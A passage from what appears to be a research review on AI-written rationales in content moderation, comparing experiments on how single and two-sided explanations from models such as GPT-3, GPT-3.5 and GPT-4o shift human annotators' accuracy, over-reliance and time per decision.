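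Two of the posts show the effect. One insisted that a person in makeup was "biologically" still a man. Without an explanation, 39.7% of annotators flagged it as toxic. This rose to 60.2% with GPT-3.5's explanation, which identified the prejudice against transgender people, and to 58.1% with the experts' explanation. The other post described Alabama as the place where eharmony and Ancestry are the same website. Eharmony is a dating service and Ancestry traces family trees, so the joke is that people in Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Without an explanation, 55.4% of annotators flagged the post. This fell to 39.8% with GPT-3.5's explanation and rose to 60.0% with the experts' explanation.

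GPT-3.5 explained nine of the ten harmless posts correctly, but this was the set on which its explanations lowered accuracy. When answers were scored only as toxic or not toxic, annotators with GPT-3.5's explanations were 2.4 points behind those with the experts' explanations. With all four labels they were 9.8 points behind, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong degree, such as "Allow" where the answer was "Lenient". The experts' explanations probably helped here because the experts knew what distinguished the labels. Their sample explanation for a complaint about the rain, "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate", closely matches the definition of "Lenient". A model that does not have the platform's policy in its prompt can write a true explanation that leaves out the distinction the moderator needs.

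The expert results are best read as an upper limit. The people who wrote those explanations had also chosen the posts and agreed on the answers, and no working platform has explanations that are always right. The choice of posts also put GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues took their difficult posts from those an automatic toxicity classifier had got wrong, which are likely to be hard for other models too. But platforms tend to send such posts to people, so the selection is fairly realistic.

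GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Zhang and colleagues noted that GPT-4 was right on eight of the ten subtly toxic posts. If *e* were 0.2 and the influence stayed the same, annotators' accuracy on those posts would rise from 56.4% to about 60%. If people follow a more accurate model more readily, *I* would grow and some of the gain would disappear.

### Arguments about common sense

BiasX gave each annotator one explanation per post, and none was deliberately written to support the wrong label. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 argue both ways about hateful tweets. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, did something similar with a newer model and 100 everyday questions that people can answer without help. Half were about social situations and half about general knowledge. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For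 each question they used the correct answer, in this case "bedroom", and one incorrect answer.

For each answer, GPT-4o then wrote one argument that it was plausible and one that it was implausible. The prompt required it to take the assigned side "no matter what", in no more than two sentences. Crowdworkers in the United States, all with at least an undergraduate degree, rated the answers from 1 ("Impossible") to 5 ("Very Likely") after seeing the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each of the 200 answers in each of these three conditions, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The ratings without any argument came from a 2024 study by Palta and other colleagues.

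| Arguments shown | Social questions, correct answer | Social questions, incorrect answer | General knowledge, correct answer | General knowledge, incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2024 study) | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) |
| Against | 2.72 (−1.39) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) |
| Both | 3.36 (−0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

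Numbers in brackets are changes from the 2024 ratings. The first row was calculated from the published changes, so its last digit may be off by one.

The safest comparison is between the second and third rows, because it uses only new ratings. An argument for an answer raised its score by 0.6 to 1.1 points compared with an argument against it, on a scale only four points wide. The arguments had this effect even though participants could have answered the questions without help.

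Oddly, an argument for a correct answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher H. P. Grice's view that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Someone who argues that an obvious truth is "plausible" therefore seems to concede that it is only plausible. The rating scale may have encouraged this reading, because its middle point was also called "Plausible". For example, one question asked where a teacher was playing an upright piano for students. GPT-4o argued that "music room" was a plausible choice, and the answer's average rating fell by a full point.

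The lower ratings of correct answers may instead reflect a difference between raters. The baseline was borrowed from another study, so different people rated the answers with and without arguments, and a slightly stricter group would lower these ratings by itself. Palta and colleagues also collected ratings from 17 language models, all within the new study, and the models rated correct answers higher when given a supporting argument. For the social questions, the overall change in people's ratings with supporting arguments was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). However, stricter raters would not explain why supporting arguments raised people's ratings of incorrect answers by almost half a point.

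Arguments against an answer moved ratings most, partly because of the limits of the scale. An answer rated 4.35 can rise by only 0.65 points but can fall by more than three. Incorrect answers had about twice as much room to rise as to fall, yet arguments for and against them had almost equal effects. Arguments against also had the larger effects in a statistical model that Palta and colleagues fitted to account for each answer's starting point.

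Another reason is that a common-sense conclusion holds only as long as nothing unusual is going on, so a single unusual circumstance is enough to weaken it. A dropped glass will probably break, but Palta and colleagues point out that it may bounce if it lands on a trampoline. An argument that the glass will break repeats what people already assumed, whereas the trampoline is something new to consider. Even a poor objection can lower a rating. In one question about what Riley had to do before covering their arms with a blanket to keep warm, the correct answer is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's objection was that Riley must already have had the blanket. This does not explain where the blanket came from, but the answer's average rating still fell by 3.2 points.

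People who saw both arguments gave ratings that mostly lay between those produced by each argument alone. Compared with ratings given without arguments, correct answers scored 0.65 to 0.75 points lower, while incorrect answers scored about the same. Palta and colleagues suggest that the argument for an answer discourages low ratings and the argument against it discourages high ones, which leaves the middle of the scale. Every display narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers. For the social questions, the gap was 1.77 points without arguments, 1.03 with arguments for, 0.87 with arguments against and 0.97 with both. For the general knowledge questions, it shrank from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46.

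Palta and colleagues also report a strong anchoring effect, because answers rated higher without an argument rose less, or fell more, when people saw one. This is not anchoring in the usual sense, since the people who saw the arguments had never seen the earlier ratings and could not have been influenced by them. A scale with a fixed top would produce the same pattern, and so would the random error in an average of only five ratings.

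Moderators do not rate plausibility, and they have a policy to consult. Removing a harmless post is also an error in a way that giving "bedroom" a lower rating is not. Still, a machine's two-sentence argument swayed people even on matters of common sense, where they might be expected to ignore it. A moderator who feels sure that the festival comment is about costumes might be just as easy to unsettle.

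### Thinking harder or deferring

Zhang and colleagues built BiasX to make people think harder. In their account, a moderator in a hurry relies on shortcuts, such as passing any post without a slur, and an explanation interrupts them. The rival account is that people take the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is sound and accept it without testing the reasons.

Both accounts predict that a rationale will make people more accurate when the model is right. They differ over *W*, people's accuracy when the model is wrong. If people defer, the rationale should lower *W*. If people think harder, they should notice at least some bad arguments, and *W* should hold steady or rise.

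The best result in BiasX does not settle whether annotators deferred to the explanations, because the experts' explanations were always right and annotators would have improved even by following them blindly. They did not always follow them, since they still misjudged more than a third of the subtly toxic posts. The drop on the Alabama post suggests deference, because annotators could have noticed the explanation's mistake by thinking about what the two websites do.

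Annotators can spend extra time working out what a hint means as well as examining the post. Zhang and colleagues cite the extra four seconds per post as a sign of more careful thought, but annotators who saw only the name of a targeted group, one or two words long, took nearly as much extra time. More of them found the task mentally demanding (56%, against 41% of those with full explanations), and their overall accuracy did not improve.

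The results of Palta and colleagues are mixed evidence that rationales make people think. Objections had a strong effect, which fits this idea because an objection brings up a circumstance people had overlooked. But careful thought should also have helped people separate good answers from bad ones, and the gap between the two narrowed.

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain why older research left open whether explanations help people understand or simply persuade them to follow the AI. In many experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people, so either effect could have improved people's results. In studies where people and AI were about equally accurate, explanations did not improve results over showing the AI's answer alone, and they increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

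In an early test with a language model, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave people ChatGPT's explanations of whether a claim was true. The explanations helped people, except when the explanations were wrong but convincing. Each explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, but people who saw only retrieved evidence weren't told the verdict. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict.

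Three newer experiments can, because each compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who saw the same kind of answer plus a one-sided explanation. One is the study by Kim and colleagues. In another, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge whether a model had correctly solved problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The third is a second study by Cohen and colleagues, who used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers and explanations from ChatGPT-5. The arrows run from the answer alone to the answer with an explanation:

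| Task | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (Kim) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Exam problems (Palod) | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Logic questions (Cohen) | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

On both the obscure facts and the exam problems, explanations pulled people towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if they were deferring to it. The losses on wrong answers are small. On the exam problems, with 25 people per group, the loss is about four judgments in a hundred. The result for obscure facts is firmer, because Kim and colleagues preregistered their analysis and found a statistically significant difference between the effect of explanations on accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

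In the exam experiment, deferring to the AI did not make people less accurate overall, because the AI was right half the time and people gained more accuracy when it was right than they lost when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was 43.9% with a one-sided explanation and 47.3% with the answer alone. The explanation looks helpful by this measure, even though people who saw it accepted more wrong answers.

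The logic questions are the best evidence that rationales can make people think harder. ChatGPT-5's explanations increased agreement with its correct answers and helped people find the right answer when it was wrong. With explanations, participants answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Explanations written by experts helped less. However, each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of the two is probably wrong. Even with explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

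Reasons for a wrong answer can probably help people solve an LSAT question because the question contains everything needed to solve it. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question's text and notice a step that does not fit. Someone reading about obscure facts can only check whether the explanation contradicts itself. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. Across the wrong answers, 69.7% of participants agreed with the answer when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, so other features of those questions may have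 contributed to the difference.

Having the necessary information on the screen doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes. The visual puzzles in a further experiment by Cohen and colleagues also showed everything needed to solve them, but people given a written explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes. This was the lowest rate of any form of help, although the differences between the forms were not statistically significant. People may not bother to check a paragraph against an arrangement of shapes because it is hard work.

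*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment from Google DeepMind, varied which parts of a rationale people saw. Crowdworkers checked whether sentences written by the model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected passages, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of its output. The analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

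Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With the search results and quoted passages but no reasoning or verdict, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0%, and only the first increase was statistically significant. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 86% of the sentences it judged correctly but did significantly worse than unaided people on the others. Neither the verdict by itself nor reasoning without a verdict caused a significant drop in accuracy.

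This fits what each kind of reason adds to a label. Quoted passages direct attention but leave the interpretation to the reader. An argument that leads to a stated verdict gives people a finished answer that looks checked, and many don't think further. For the festival comment, the equivalent of quoted passages would be a note that the dancers in front wear silver masks and that "alien" can also mean a foreigner.

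People who trust a model's conclusion more also seem to pay less attention to the steps behind it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with errors in them. Those who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more found fewer of the errors. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because people who miss an error have no reason to lose trust.

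Together, the newer experiments suggest that people usually defer when a rationale comes with a verdict. They seem to think harder only when they can easily check the argument against something in front of them. Some moderation rationales can be checked this way, such as a claim about the masks, which a moderator can verify by looking at the photograph. A claim that people in the town commonly use "alien" as an insult for Somalis is much harder to test, and the moderator may have to accept it or ignore it.

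Experience also matters, because the better people are at a task, the more accuracy they can lose by following a model that is worse at it. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of crowdworkers after they had practised, the workers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted passages no longer helped them, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than people without help.

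*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who have far more practice than these crowdworkers. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third appeared alone, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags marking, for example, the targeted group and the dehumanising comparison. In each set, 10% were harmless, and another 10% broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation when one was shown. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the policy rule saved no time. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts and those with wrong explanations.

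The experiment detected no deference among these moderators, but they also did not take the explanations very seriously. When the display gave the policy rule, 80% reported looking at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it, although 60% used the tags consistently. Calabrese and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from crowdworkers, which may be less reliable than the moderators' own judgments. The tags also came from an existing dataset and only pointed to parts of the post. A moderator can dismiss a badly placed tag at a glance but needs longer to spot the error in a fluent paragraph that misreads the Alabama joke.

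## Showing a rationale for each side

Finding the flaw in a fluent rationale takes effort, and many participants in the experiments above missed it. With a dual rationale, the model does part of this work by presenting the opposing argument alongside the first.

Whether showing a rationale for each side helps depends on several assumptions. One is that single rationales do harm. They did some harm on the obscure facts and the exam problems, but on the LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues used, one-sided explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Another is that the harm comes from the missing counterargument. If people instead defer because the screen shows them an answer, removing the answer might work as well as adding an argument.

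For this format to help, the model has to produce a sound argument for the right label on posts where its own label is wrong. It may not be able to. GPT-3.5's explanation of the Alabama joke missed what the two websites had in common, and telling it to argue for "toxic" might not have supplied that fact. Readers must also recognise the sounder argument, even when the other is better written. Finally, what they gain on posts the model gets wrong has to outweigh both what they lose on posts it gets right and the extra reading time.

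### Miller's evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) makes the fullest argument for two-sided help. It compares two imaginary friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and will do the same for any alternative, but never gives you an answer. Miller argues that most AI systems that explain themselves resemble Bluster, because they give reasons for one answer and offer no help with any other if the user finds it unconvincing. Explaining why the system chose A rather than B does not solve this problem, because the explanation is still an argument for A.

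Miller attributes many bad decisions to fixation, in which people look for evidence for one possibility and stop considering others. A recommendation on the screen can cause this. Research on experts suggests a better routine. They use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

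Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for decision support that gives evidence for and against several options and recommends none. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely. A doctor who selects one of them, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way.

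A dual rationale is a more limited version of Miller's proposal. It usually concerns a single label and appears whether or not the moderator wants it, whereas Miller would let the user decide which options to examine and when.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are rare enough to leave time for exploring, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. A moderator working through a queue of comments is making decisions at scale, but one hearing an appeal against an account suspension may have the stakes and time Miller describes. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence is unlikely to be less work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, adds that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Only three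 of more than 100 people in an audience preferred Bluster when asked Miller's question at a talk, but they were choosing a friend to consult about a difficult decision, which is different from choosing a screen to use for a whole shift.

### GPT-3 on both sides of a tweet

Wang and colleagues tested dual rationales on hate speech with 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States. They used GPT-3, a model from 2020 that is now long out of date, to write the rationales. The study presented 100 tweets in eight displays. One showed the tweet alone. Three added a short rationale for "hateful", a short rationale for "non-hateful", or both side by side. GPT-3 wrote these in response to "Please explain why this tweet is hateful" or its non-hateful counterpart. Three more displays did the same with longer rationales, which GPT-3 wrote when the request also included "Let's think step-by-step". The last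 added only background context.

Three people rated each tweet in each display, from 1 for non-hateful to 5 for hateful, which works out at one tweet per person. The table gives the average ratings, with the tweets divided by the majority label in the original dataset:

| Display | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short rationale for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
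| Short rationale for "non-hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short rationales | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step rationale for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step rationale for "non-hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step rationales | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Background context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

Without help, people rated the non-hateful tweets 3.16 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many of these tweets contain slurs or swearing, so they were not obviously harmless. A short rationale for "hateful" raised the average by 0.48 points, and one for "non-hateful" lowered it by 0.43. The influence of the short rationales was therefore 3.64 − 2.73 = 0.91 points, on a scale four points wide. With both rationales, the average was 3.14, almost the same as without help.

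That could happen because two opposite effects cancel out. The results for hateful tweets are the best support in the table for dual rationales. The short rationale for "hateful" had no effect alone, and the one for "non-hateful" lowered the average by 0.39. If the two effects simply added up, showing both rationales should have produced an average of about 3.55. The actual average was 3.97, so the argument for "hateful" seems to have stopped a bad defence of the tweet from lowering the average.

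The effect of a single rationale depended on its length. The step-by-step argument for "hateful" barely changed the ratings of non-hateful tweets but raised those of hateful tweets by 0.43 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to produce convoluted reasons to justify the wrong label at length, and that readers noticed. Background context also had an effect, significantly lowering the ratings of non-hateful tweets.

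### Unchanged averages, changed verdicts

Wang and colleagues recommend showing both arguments side by side, which they say can significantly reduce the risk of misleading moderators. The averages cannot establish this. If a display moved five tweets from 2 to 4 and another five from 4 to 2, all ten verdicts would change but the average would stay at 3.

The researchers therefore also counted verdicts. They treated ratings of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", and took the majority verdict of the three raters. The short dual rationales moved the averages by no more than 0.02 points, but they changed the verdict on a significant number of tweets compared with what people had decided without help. The step-by-step dual rationales changed fewer verdicts.

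Wang and colleagues call these changed verdicts misclassifications, and report that GPT-3's explanations caused them on roughly 20% of tweets. But they counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict differed from that of three other people who had seen no rationale. Neither group applied a platform's policy, and either could have been wrong. In one tweet, the writer told someone to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. The three raters who saw no rationale rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. Three others rated it 4, 1 and 4 after reading that it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. The one additional high rating reversed the verdict, even though one rater in the second group found the tweet less hateful than anyone in the first group did.

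Groups of three also disagree by chance. If 80% of all possible raters would call a tweet hateful, a group of three produces a majority for "hateful" 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Two such groups reach different verdicts 18.6% of the time (2 × 0.896 × 0.104), even if nobody sees a rationale. If only 60% of raters would call it hateful, the two groups differ about 46% of the time. A second unaided group would have shown how many of the changed verdicts were due to chance. The single rationales had a real effect, because the averages moved in the direction each one supported, but the 20% probably overstates it.

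The step-by-step pairs gave the better result but were longer, averaging 173 words compared with 75 for the short pairs, and some did not fit on one phone screen. Of the 300 people who received them, 69 rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. When Wang and colleagues left these 69 out, the number of changed verdicts fell further. Reading both sides may protect people from error, or people who scroll to the end may be more careful in general. Leaving out 69 ratings also leaves at least 23 tweets with fewer than three ratings, and if a tweet's two remaining raters disagree, there is no majority verdict to compare.

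### Reporting illegal posts

Sekwenz and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their posts had right answers and the AI was wrong by design. Their 450 participants in Germany acted as platform users, not moderators. Users can report illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act and are asked to give reasons. The participants had to choose which provision of German law a post broke. The illegal posts were based on court cases and included a photograph of a banned flag, a call to burn down offices, a description of refugees as an infestation and an offer of opioids without prescription.

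The participants were in three groups of 150. The first had no AI help. The second saw one recommended provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

The planted errors were near misses, overbroad errors or out-of-scope errors. If the correct provision was incitement to hatred, a near miss would be the provision on incitement to crime, an overbroad error would be the one on defaming religions, and an out-of-scope error would be one on private images. To plant the same error in the two-sided display, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and played down the others. Some provisions had little more than placeholder text.

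When the AI was wrong, people chose the right provision 74.0% of the time if they saw arguments for and against several provisions, and 46.0% of the time if they saw one recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two-sided display helped most when the AI's suggestion was a near miss. It helped less when the suggestion was out of scope, probably because many people rejected such suggestions anyway.

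The 28-point advantage does not belong to the opposing arguments alone. The group with one recommendation also had an answer highlighted for them, so the two displays differed in two ways at once. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) separates these changes in a different task, in which 302 people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. A model rated how strongly features such as age and location counted for or against each price. Some participants saw the model's prediction with the evidence about that price, some saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and some saw the evidence about all three prices with the prediction hidden:

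| Display | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all prices, prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction accounted for nearly all of the drop in agreement with a wrong model. The evidence about the other prices instead helped people make better use of the model when it was right. If the same holds for illegal posts, much of the 28 points came from removing the highlighted answer. However, a platform cannot copy the middle display with prose, because a rationale that argues for "hateful" reveals the label.

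The two-sided display had other limits. With correct assistance, the median time per decision rose from 204 to 236 seconds, although the evidence was borderline. Participants also had to write reasons for each report, which trained raters scored for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality. No group, including the one without AI, did reliably better than another on any of these measures. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that arguments for and against help people choose a provision but not explain their reasons. The form may also have evened out the scores by prompting everyone for the legal elements.

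Showing a rationale for each side also did not make people more restrained. After overbroad errors, 91.7% of those with two-sided help chose a severe action such as removal or suspension, compared with 81.5% of those with one recommendation, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call this over-removal, but all these posts were illegal, and removing many of them would be reasonable.

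False alarms would matter more to a moderator, but the experiment provides little evidence about them because the researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts. Their accuracy analyses also compare the two kinds of AI help only with each other, so they do not show whether either was better than no help.

### How often the model has to be wrong

The results on illegal posts make it possible to estimate when two sides are worth showing. Let *e* be the share of posts on which the model is wrong. By the formula for overall accuracy, the two displays do equally well when:

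(1 − *e*) × 86.7 + *e* × 46.0 = (1 − *e*) × 82.0 + *e* × 74.0

This simplifies to (1 − *e*) × 4.7 = *e* × 28.0, so *e* = 4.7/32.7, or about 14%. If the model is wrong on 5% of posts, accuracy would be 84.7% with one recommendation and 81.6% with two-sided help. If it is wrong on 30%, accuracy would be 74.5% and 79.6%, respectively.

The 14% threshold is only illustrative. It depends heavily on the 4.7-point difference, which has a rough 95% confidence interval from 3.5 points in favour of the two-sided display to 12.9 points in favour of the single recommendation. Across that interval, the error rate above which the two-sided display is better ranges from zero to about 32%, even if the 28-point advantage is exact. The calculation also treats people's trust in the model as fixed, counts all errors as equally bad and leaves out the extra time.

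Another task gives a very different answer. In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, one group of 16 crowdworkers saw GPT-3.5's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and another group of 16 saw an argument for each side:

| Task | Accuracy when the model was right, one side → both sides | Accuracy when the model was wrong, one side → both sides | Break-even error rate |
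|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts (Sekwenz) | 86.7% → 82.0% | 46.0% → 74.0% | 14% |
| Factual claims (GPT-3.5) | 87% → 73% | 35% → 56% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims, well below the break-even rate of 40%. By these figures, showing both sides lowered overall accuracy by about six points. People still did better with both sides than with no help. Without help, they were right on 61% of the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and 49% of the others. Wikipedia passages alone worked about as well as the two-sided explanations, with 79% and 54% accuracy on the same two groups, but people needed two and a half minutes per claim to read them.

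A platform would have to measure its break-even rate with its own posts and moderators. The relevant error rate is the model's rate on posts that reach human review, which can be much higher than its overall rate. The study by Hakimi and colleagues suggests that rate can be above 40% even for the much newer GPT-5.2. If it is, showing both sides could be worthwhile based on the fact-checking figures too.

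### False balance

Showing moderators a rationale for each side can make a clear violation look like an open question. Suppose someone writes under a photograph of masked festival dancers that the dancers are vermin and should be driven out of town. The masks do not explain this comment, but a model told to argue against removal will still produce an argument, perhaps that the commenter is quoting somebody else. The moderator then sees that weak argument beside the sound one for removal.

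The drop from 87% to 73% in the fact-checking experiment suggests that showing both rationales has a real drawback. So does the plausibility study by Palta and colleagues, where seeing both arguments narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. The tweet experiment suggests otherwise, since readers rated hateful tweets no less hateful with both short rationales than with none. But readers rated GPT-3's short defences of hateful tweets only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and a current model would probably write better ones.

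Miller's skin-lesion tool avoids some of this problem by setting unlikely diagnoses aside before it presents any evidence. A moderation tool could also leave out the argument for a label if the model finds nothing in the post, the thread or the policy to support it. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a similar signal by accident when it was prompted to argue for opposite answers but wrote two explanations that supported the same one. When people saw two-sided explanations, they based 26.9% of their judgments on such agreement. But a missing argument works as a recommendation, because a moderator who sees a case for "hateful" and an empty space for "not hateful" knows which label the model favours. The model can also be wrong about which cases are clear.

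### Order and length

When Wang and colleagues showed an argument for each side, they put the one for "hateful" first. They suspect that some people read only that argument and so judged harmless tweets too harshly. Randomising the order would stop such errors from always favouring removal, but it would not stop people from reading only one side. Putting both arguments on one screen would address that more directly, if they are short enough to fit.

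The opposing argument could also appear separately, as a second opinion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that second opinions have reduced overreliance in some situations, and that it is unclear whether explicitly comparing two answers would weaken this effect.

Length is harder to deal with, because the longer pairs in the tweet experiment misled people less. At 240 words a minute, a 173-word pair takes 43 seconds to read and a 75-word pair takes 19. The crowdworkers in BiasX typically spent 10.6 seconds on a post without help. For most queues, a dual rationale of either length would multiply the time per post, which is a reason to keep it for hard cases.

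Letting people open the arguments only when they want them might save time, and it is closer to what Miller proposed. Kornowicz (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared difference from the truth, so 0 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

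| Help | Average score (lower is better) | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| AI's estimate only | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 s |
| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in score could be due to chance, but there is no sign that control over the evidence helped. Of the 91 people who had buttons to open each side, 62.6% opened both every time. When participants later described how they had decided, those with buttons mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people without help. The people with buttons may have left part of the thinking to the AI, even though it made no recommendation.

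Guessing incomes from statistical evidence is very different from reading a post, and the AI was not much better at guessing than the participants. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people will examine evidence carefully once they control it.

### When one side is better written

People who read two arguments may choose the more convincing one instead of checking either. In the fact-checking experiment, 41.8% of judgments with two-sided explanations were based on which side seemed stronger. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. GPT-3.5's supporting argument contained the same error, while its opposing argument correctly ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia as evidence, and a reader could not tell which one was wrong.

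Relying on the stronger argument works if it usually supports the right answer. Wang and colleagues asked people who had seen a single rationale how persuasive it was, from 1 to 5:

| Rationale | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Short, for "hateful" | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Short, for "non-hateful" | 3.03 | 2.33 |
| Step-by-step, for "hateful" | 3.27 | 3.38 |
| Step-by-step, for "non-hateful" | 3.21 | 2.79 |

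On hateful tweets, the more persuasive argument was usually the one that matched the dataset's label, but on non-hateful tweets, the short argument for "hateful" was still more persuasive. A reader who always followed the more persuasive of two short rationales would therefore tend to remove too much. Pointing to a slur and calling it offensive is easier than explaining why the context makes it acceptable. With step-by-step rationales, the two sides were almost equally persuasive on non-hateful tweets, which may be one reason why those pairs misled fewer people.

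People are not always persuaded by a skilful argument for the wrong answer. In the experiment on illegal posts, the wrong provision had the stronger supporting arguments, but people still chose the right one 74.0% of the time. They could compare the post with the names of the provisions, and a call to burn down offices fits "public incitement to crime" however strong the arguments for another provision are. Moderators have less to check the arguments against when the disagreement is about what the writer meant.

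### When annotators' reasons conflict

Showing a rationale for each side creates a false balance only when the case is clear, so it would help to know which posts people disagree about for good reasons. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines annotators' reasons as well as their labels, though these reasons are highlighted words, not free text. One of its two datasets is HateXplain, which has about 20,000 posts and is the source of the tweets Wang and colleagues used. The other has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, labelled by two experts.

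Muscato and colleagues report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement in HateXplain was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. The experts agreed more, at 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. Muscato and colleagues also cite earlier work in which annotators chose the same label for different reasons.

A dual rationale suits some of these disagreements better than others. If one annotator calls the festival comment hateful because of "aliens" and another calls it harmless because of "look like", each has noticed something the other may have missed, so it is useful to show a moderator both readings. If both highlight "aliens" but choose different labels, they may disagree about what the word means here, which two rationales can show. They may also disagree about how offensive a comment must be to count as hateful. Two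 rationales would only restate that dispute, which the platform has to settle in its policy. If people agree on the label but give different reasons, an argument for the opposite label would create a dispute that didn't exist. A second reason for the same label would be more useful, for example by helping a moderator find the right policy clause.

Some disagreements among annotators are just mistakes, so a split is a reason to look for a serious argument on each side but doesn't prove that both sides have one.

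New posts have no annotations, so a platform would have to predict which ones divide people. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on the full spread of labels, such as two thirds "hateful" and one third "normal", instead of the majority label alone. This brought the predictions closer to the annotators' actual split in both datasets, but with only one of their two training methods.

The averages published by Wang and colleagues don't show whether dual rationales help more on posts that divide annotators. Half of the tweets in their study had split the original annotators, but the averages combine these with the unanimous ones.

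## Hallucinated and unfaithful rationales

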